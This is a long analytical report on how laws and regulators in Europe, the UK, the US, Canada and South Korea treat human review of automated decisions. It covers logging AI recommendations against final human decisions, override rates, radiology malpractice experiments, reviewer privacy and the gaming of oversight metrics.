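Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. There must also be safeguards, usually including the right to have a human step in.

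The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, and pointed out that lenders made the decisions.

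The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The phrase comes from the German court that referred the case, which had also found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) argues that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. A credit agency could therefore argue for a different result if it had data showing that the lenders it supplies behave differently.

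Take 1,000 invented applications to a lender that buys such scores:

| | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|
| Low score | 2 | 98 |
| Adequate score | 600 | 300 |

The lender departed from the score in 302 cases, an override rate of 30%, but 300 of those overrides were refusals of people with adequate scores. A low score still led to refusal 98% of the time, which is very close to what the German court found. If the lender had instead approved 40 of the 100 low scorers, it would be hard to say that a low score decided the outcome. How lenders treat people with low scores is what counts, and a high overall override rate can hide this by making a lender look independent.

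Even the 98% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. The lender could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of applications, as in the Dane County bail trial. The judgment doesn't require such an experiment, but a lender that had run one would have much better evidence of how strongly it relied on the score.

The judgment makes a credit agency such as SCHUFA responsible under Article 22 for something that depends on what lenders do with its scores. The lenders have the decisions, so an agency that wants to contest its responsibility has to get those decisions from them and match them to its scores.

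The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully. That is a good reason to keep evidence of human review, but neither this duty nor Article 22 mentions overrides or explicitly requires anyone to store the original output beside the final decision.

### What European regulators tell organisations to record

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance on meaningful human intervention. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help in organising human review. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output and using that rate as a starting point for further investigation.

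In addition to override rates, the draft suggests asking reviewers to make several decisions before the algorithm does and comparing their decisions with the algorithm's, which amounts to collecting first judgments. It also recommends planting misleading outputs to see whether reviewers notice, and mixing some randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected. Including randomly chosen people would help with selective labels.

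The draft uses Polish job centres to show how a low override rate can mislead. When the centres introduced a profiling algorithm, a handbook for staff said that the system recorded every change. A trainer reportedly warned staff not to correct profiles, saying the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm.

In August 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked the country's tax administration to examine more than 100 tools that select cases for closer attention. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and didn't know for a few. The authority told it to check whether the reported intervention was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. The authority can't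 simply accept that a person was involved, because the oldest tool dates from the mid-1990s, and for many older ones the tax administration couldn't produce documents showing that it had examined the risk of discrimination.

Under British legislation, a decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended with full effect from 5 February 2026, applies the same wording to the police and other law-enforcement bodies.

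The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains the test in draft guidance from March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things a reviewer should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits
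- take into account the relevant data and factors

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, and the ICO says occasional spot checks aren't enough. If a recruiter opens 900 of 1,000 applications that an AI has recommended rejecting and overrules it on 90, the override rate among those 900 is 10%, but the other 100 applications had no meaningful human involvement. To identify those 100, the employer needs a record of whether each application was displayed to the recruiter. By the same reasoning, most prescriptions in the final stage of Utah's acne pilot would be solely automated under the British test, because a physician checks only a weekly sample.

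The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example that passes the test, in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's scores and interview answers, can also see their CVs, and then decides. But the ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. An employer's description of its process isn't a reliable way to distinguish these two situations, but a log of what recruiters opened, and for how long, might be.

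The draft tells organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision, but its explanation of the test doesn't mention agreement or override rates. The ICO's more specific audit advice, *Human review*, calls for a log of overrides with the reasons for them, and a log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered. An organisation that kept both logs could calculate an override rate, though the ICO doesn't tell it to.

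According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO said regular monitoring reports needed to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the AI and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. That seems to me a better instruction than logging only overrides, which misses rubber-stamping.

The British guidance may become more important because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, as Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, so there may be time to add agreement rates.

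The most complete list comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes:

- recording and analysing every override
- using override frequency and error detection as performance measures
- documenting how often reviewers agree with each other
- testing reviewers periodically without the system
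- auditing a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes

An institution that did all this could answer many of the questions in the earlier sections. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS says it isn't a formal test of compliance.

### California's two definitions

California has separate AI rules for employment and privacy, and having a human reviewer make the final decision has a very different effect under each.

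The employment rules from the state's Civil Rights Council took effect in October 2025. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job or promotion. The rules therefore cover a tool that only advises a recruiter. Employers must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after making the record or taking the personnel action, whichever is later. This includes data "used in or resulting from the application of" the system.

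An AI's original score for an applicant results from applying the system, so the employer probably has to keep it even if a recruiter later changes it. The same retention rule covers applications and other personnel records, which would normally show whom the employer hired. It probably also covers records of job offers, which the study of managers who overruled a hiring test lacked. The rule doesn't expressly require a shared identifier linking the score to the decision, so an employer could keep both in a form that makes them hard to match.

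The employment rules don't require anyone to analyse overrides. But under these rules, evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, is relevant in a discrimination case, so employers have some reason to check whether their recruiters correct the system's mistakes or add their own.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must:

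1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision

Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If their reviewers pass the test, the duties to notify people and let them opt out don't apply. This gives businesses a strong incentive to say that their reviewers pass, but the definition doesn't require them to keep a record that proves it. Overrides are good evidence that a reviewer has the authority to change decisions, but weaker evidence that the reviewer meets the second requirement. A reviewer with 1,000 cases could analyse 20 carefully, overrule the AI in five of those and accept its output in the other 980 without analysis.

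### Colorado, Canada and South Korea

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions, then postponed it. In 2026, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, so adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a company.

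Companies must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. This doesn't appear to require them to keep each original recommendation, although they might need it to explain or reconsider an adverse decision. The 2024 law would have done little more to preserve recommendations, because its main records were impact assessments, which would have described the kinds of output a system produced rather than what it recommended about a particular person.

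Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not private companies. It applies to technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and requires departments to document the technology's decisions and monitor its outcomes. At the two highest of the directive's four impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

A department finds the impact level by filling in a questionnaire. It includes questions on whether an audit trail will record all the system's recommendations or decisions, the version that produced them and the authorised decision-maker, and whether the department will log overrides. Good answers earn points, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. Canada thus rewards departments for keeping most of a paired record, but a department that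 answers "no" to the override question can still get the reduction by earning enough points on other questions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes some systems for hiring and loan decisions, must arrange human supervision and keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. A written supervision plan could satisfy much of this, and the Act doesn't expressly require a company to record what the supervisor did in each case. Korea's privacy law gives people rights over fully automated decisions, so evidence of real human involvement can matter for the same reason as in Europe.

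### The laws compared

None of the laws in this section goes as far as the EU's bank-capital rules, which require banks to analyse how overridden ratings turned out. The table adds the AI Act and California's law on AI-written police reports for comparison. It leaves out the American certification rule for health-record software because it governs what the software can export, not what hospitals keep.

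| Law | Original output kept? | Final human decision kept? | The two linked? | How long? | Duty to analyse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | No longer than necessary | No, but organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| UK GDPR | Not expressly | Draft guidance: record how the human was involved | No | No longer than necessary | No |
| California, employment | Yes | Yes, in personnel records | Not expressly | Four years | No, but bias testing can matter in court |
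| California, privacy | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | No set period for outputs | A risk assessment, but no analysis of overrides |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | At least three years for compliance records | No |
| Canada's directive | Departments must document the system's decisions | The questionnaire asks about overrides | Not expressly | Not set in the directive | Yes, of the system's outcomes |
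| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not expressly | Not expressly | No | Not set in the Act itself | Risk management, but no analysis of overrides |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Probably only if the reviewer enters it in the AI system | No | At least six months | Providers must monitor performance |
| California, police reports | Yes, the first draft | Yes, the official report | In effect | As long as the official report | No |

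## What are the objections to keeping these records?

Doctors have good reason to fear a stored AI result. If an AI flags a bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismisses it, the patient's lawyer can use the record to show that the doctor rejected a correct warning. Hindsight makes this worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

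### Mock jurors and the dismissed flag

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued for missing a cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, counting a "no" as siding with the patient.

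| What people read about the AI | Sided with the patient: bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

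A correct AI flag clearly counted against the radiologist. Telling people about the AI's false alarms eliminated this effect in the bleed case but removed less than half of it in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

A hospital that links its paired records to outcomes can calculate these error rates for its own patients, so the records that contain the damaging flag may also supply the best defence against it. But if only one flag in ten is a false alarm, that figure would presumably help the patient instead.

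The experiment also did not test whether deleting the flag would help. Its comparison group read about a radiologist who worked without AI, not about a hospital that used AI and then deleted the AI's answer.

### Does deletion protect the doctor?

Twenty years ago, radiologists argued over whether to save the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD), the older software that flags suspicious spots on mammograms. In AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* (2005), the radiologist Matthew Freedman recommended keeping them because a missing record looks as if the doctor is hiding something. James Brenner, a radiologist and lawyer, expected patients' lawyers to accuse doctors who discarded the marks of destroying evidence. Berlin disagreed, saying the signed report was enough. Most radiologists seem to have sided with Berlin. *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* (Ridley, 2015) describes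 a 2013 survey of 47 radiologists in which 72% rarely or never archived the marks and 81% worried that archived marks could increase lawsuits or liability.

Deleting the marks doesn't necessarily keep the software out of court. In an Ohio case, *Gray v. Fairview General Hospital*, an expert for the defence ran CAD on the patient's old mammogram for the trial. CAD didn't mark the cancer, and the jury found for the radiologists, although nobody knows how much the CAD result influenced the jury. A patient's lawyer could try this with newer software that does find the cancer. Berlin thought it inconceivable that a judge would allow this. If a judge did, a doctor whose hospital had deleted the original result couldn't prove that the AI had originally missed the cancer.

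Deletion therefore helps a doctor who wrongly dismissed a correct flag and hurts one who made the same mistake as the AI. It also helps the hospital, which shares liability with its doctors under the American College of Radiology's guidance, because without the records it's harder to show that the hospital bought a poor tool or gave its doctors too little time to check it. Similarly, Axon wants to avoid "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, but the defendant may have the most to lose from a missing draft. A hospital that deletes results should at least follow a consistent policy, since deleting only the embarrassing ones would look much worse.

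A more detailed record may protect the doctor. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment from March 2026 in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. In a real case, a doctor would need something like a locked first judgment to prove that earlier reading.

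AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would also help when the AI misses the abnormality. A doctor who correctly wrote "bleed" and then changed it to "no bleed" because of the AI might look worse if the first judgment were on file.

How an override looks to others also depends on what the AI recommended. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants rated rejecting the advice as less reasonable than accepting it (on average, 4.74 versus 5.45 out of 7 among the Americans, and 5.31 versus 6.03 among the German physicians). When it had recommended an unusual dose, they rated the two choices similarly.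 The record therefore seems to pose less risk to a doctor who overrides the AI to follow normal practice than to one who rejects standard advice, though even doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the midpoint.

Laws that protect quality reviews offer a partial answer. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain safety analyses out of most lawsuits if a hospital prepares them for a listed patient safety organisation. It doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other original records, and copying those records into a protected file doesn't change that. A report on which radiologists make good overrides might therefore be protected, but the AI's flag and the signed diagnosis for one patient probably wouldn't be.

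This seems a reasonable compromise to me. A patient who has been harmed can still find out what happened in their own case, and doctors can discuss their mistakes more freely. But it lets a hospital keep quiet about a pattern that future patients would want to know about.

### Do reviewers defer when someone keeps a record?

One objection is that keeping the record damages the judgment it is supposed to measure, because some doctors will agree with the AI when they shouldn't if disagreeing is risky for them. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, and that patients suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result.

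Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested this directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The AI was fake, and the researchers chose its answers, making 12 of them wrong (8 false alarms and 4 missed cancers). Before each session with AI, they told the radiologists whether its results would be saved.

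| Session | Recommended a needless scan after a false alarm | Missed a cancer the AI called normal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same cases) | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI, results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI, results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI, results kept, suspicious area boxed | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Radiologists followed more of the AI's false alarms when they thought the hospital would keep its results (*p* = 0.03). The difference in missed cancers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The analysis covers only five radiologists reading eight false alarms each, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points in false alarms followed amounts to about two of 40 readings. Wrong advice did far more damage than record-keeping. Boxing the suspicious area seems to have offset this effect of record-keeping, but that session always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

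The radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, so the pressure in a real hospital may be greater. I think the result is a reason to watch for deference when a hospital starts keeping records, but it's too small to justify keeping no records.

### Asking for reasons

Many reviewers have to explain their decisions only when they disagree with the AI. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company passes on a defence lawyer's advice to document why one rejected an AI finding. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some radiologists now do this for the AI's false alarms, and that it slows them down and causes resentment. If an explanation takes 30 seconds and the AI raises 30 false alarms a day, the radiologist spends 15 minutes a day on explanations that agreeing would not require.

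Virginia's courts provide some indirect evidence that requiring judges to give reasons discourages them from departing from guidance. Judges had to explain in writing why they departed from the sentencing guidelines but not why they ignored the risk tool's advice, and they followed the guidelines far more often. However, a guideline range is also easier to follow than a single recommendation, which may explain some of the difference.

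Not requiring reasons also has a drawback. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that Black defendants in Virginia received sentences 12% to 24% longer than others with the same risk score, and that this pattern became visible only later, when the cases were viewed in aggregate. Nobody could check the judges' reasons in individual cases because the state hadn't required judges to give any. The paper doesn't claim that requiring reasons would have reduced the disparity.

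One remedy is to also ask for reasons for a random sample of agreements. Suppose a doctor overrides 10 recommendations in 100, and the hospital asks for reasons for all 10 overrides and 10 of the 90 agreements. It can then compare the two sets and may find that the reasons for agreeing are weak. But agreeing is still easier, because the doctor must explain every override but only one in nine agreements.

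To remove the incentive completely, the software would have to pick cases, say one in five, before the doctor decides, and ask for a reason whether or not the doctor agrees with the AI. The hospital would then lose the reasons for most overrides, though it could still ask for a one-click reason, such as "image artefact" or "already treated", for overrides in the remaining cases. This is easy enough to try, and a hospital could apply the rule to randomly chosen doctors to see whether it changes their decisions.

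### Privacy and the scoring of named professionals

Paired records contain sensitive information about both the person assessed and the reviewer. Patients, applicants or defendants may not want an organisation to keep their risk scores for years, particularly if the scores were wrong, and reviewers may not want their employer to keep a list of their mistakes.

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that radiologists at a European conference in March worried that someone could use a recorded disagreement against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied that trends matter more than single cases. The AI is probably at fault if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with it, but if only one radiologist does, that radiologist may be the problem.

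That reply won't reassure the outlier, who may be the only person checking the results properly while colleagues accept them without proper checks. Distinguishing a careful outlier from a careless one requires data on outcomes, usually from more cases than one person handles in a few months. France has restricted such analysis of judges since 2019, when it became an offence to reuse their names to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour.

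A hospital can avoid some of the risk by replacing each doctor's name with a code and giving the key to someone outside the doctor's line of management. Managers would see only department totals, and a small committee could look up a name if a pattern persisted and a second reader had checked the cases. None of this works well in a small department. If one radiologist covers every Sunday night, anyone with the rota can work out which code is theirs, so reports shouldn't break down results by shift.

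Pseudonyms don't take the records outside European data protection law either, since someone can still link them back to a person.

A log of patients' cases can store a pointer to each scan instead of another copy. Once the hospital has linked the outcome, it can delete the patient's identifier and keep the recommendation, decision and result. It could not then correct the outcome if a cancer appeared later, so it has to wait until the follow-up period ends before deleting the identifier. The length of that period varies far more than the fixed retention periods in most laws allow for.

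Reviewers may also object less if they learn the results of their decisions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students. The tutors disliked not knowing whether their corrections made any difference, and a redesigned interface didn't fix this. In medicine, a record could let a radiologist learn six months later that a flag they rejected was a real cancer.

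### Gaming the numbers

Once an override rate becomes a target, reviewers can meet it without reviewing cases properly. If an employer wants at least 5% of recommendations overridden, a reviewer with 1,000 cases who has found 20 real mistakes needs 30 more overrides. The easiest way to get them is to reverse 30 borderline cases. If the AI was right in 18 of those, the reversals add 18 mistakes and correct 12, which makes the decisions worse overall.

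Organisations also have a motive to manipulate their override rates. Where regulators treat rare overrides as a sign that a decision was really automated, a company can make a few harmless overrides to look compliant. A maximum rate, like the 10% that bank examiners are said to watch for, gives companies a motive to keep overrides low.

Other measures have their own loopholes. Reviewers can leave a case open on the screen while they make coffee, or type a careless first judgment because they know they can change it. Even the share of overrides that were right is easy to inflate:

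| | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Share right | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| Active reviewer | 40 | 10 | 80% | 30 |

The net gain is a better measure, but it depends on how many mistakes the AI makes in each reviewer's cases, and on outcome data that may be missing. It would be safer to keep all these numbers out of pay and promotion decisions, and to have a second person judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. The sample check is harder to game because the first reviewer doesn't know which cases will be sampled.

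### What if accuracy isn't the point?

On one view, a human reviewer can be worth having even if they predict defaults no better than the algorithm. Suppose a bank refuses a man a loan because he missed several payments, and he wants to explain that he was in hospital at the time. He may value being heard by someone who could change the decision, even if it stays the same. European law recognises this interest through the GDPR, whose safeguards for automated decisions usually include the rights to have a human step in, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision.

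Another reason for review that has little to do with accuracy is that someone has to answer for the decision. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also argues that measuring accuracy already involves a value judgment, in choosing what to predict and how to score the predictions. For example, a court that scores its judges only on reoffending has chosen to give no weight to mercy.

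Green is much more sceptical of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021; journal version 2022). He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look respectable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if its case were approved in a democratic public review.

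These positions are closer than they look. A hearing before someone who can't or won't change the decision does little for the applicant's dignity, and Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. Whether reviewers have that power is partly a factual question. Suppose 500 refused applicants send a bank an explanation and the log shows that reviewers opened 40 of them. The other 460 people got no hearing, however accurate the refusals were. If reviewers opened all 500 and changed three decisions, it's harder to tell whether the applicants got a real hearing. Most of the explanations may have been weak, or the reviewers may have made up their minds beforehand. An auditor would have to read some of the explanations and replies, because no log can show whether a reviewer had an open mind.

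Green's test requires evidence before a system is adopted, but an ordinary log starts only when people begin using the system. Silent mode and a trial that randomly hides the advice can supply some of that evidence. After adoption, paired records can show whether the oversight still works as the agency promised.

The records could also become part of the problem that Green describes. An agency could answer every complaint by pointing to its complete log of human decisions, even if nobody had ever analysed it. This would be harder if the agency had to analyse the log, publish the results, and say in advance what result would make it stop using the algorithm.
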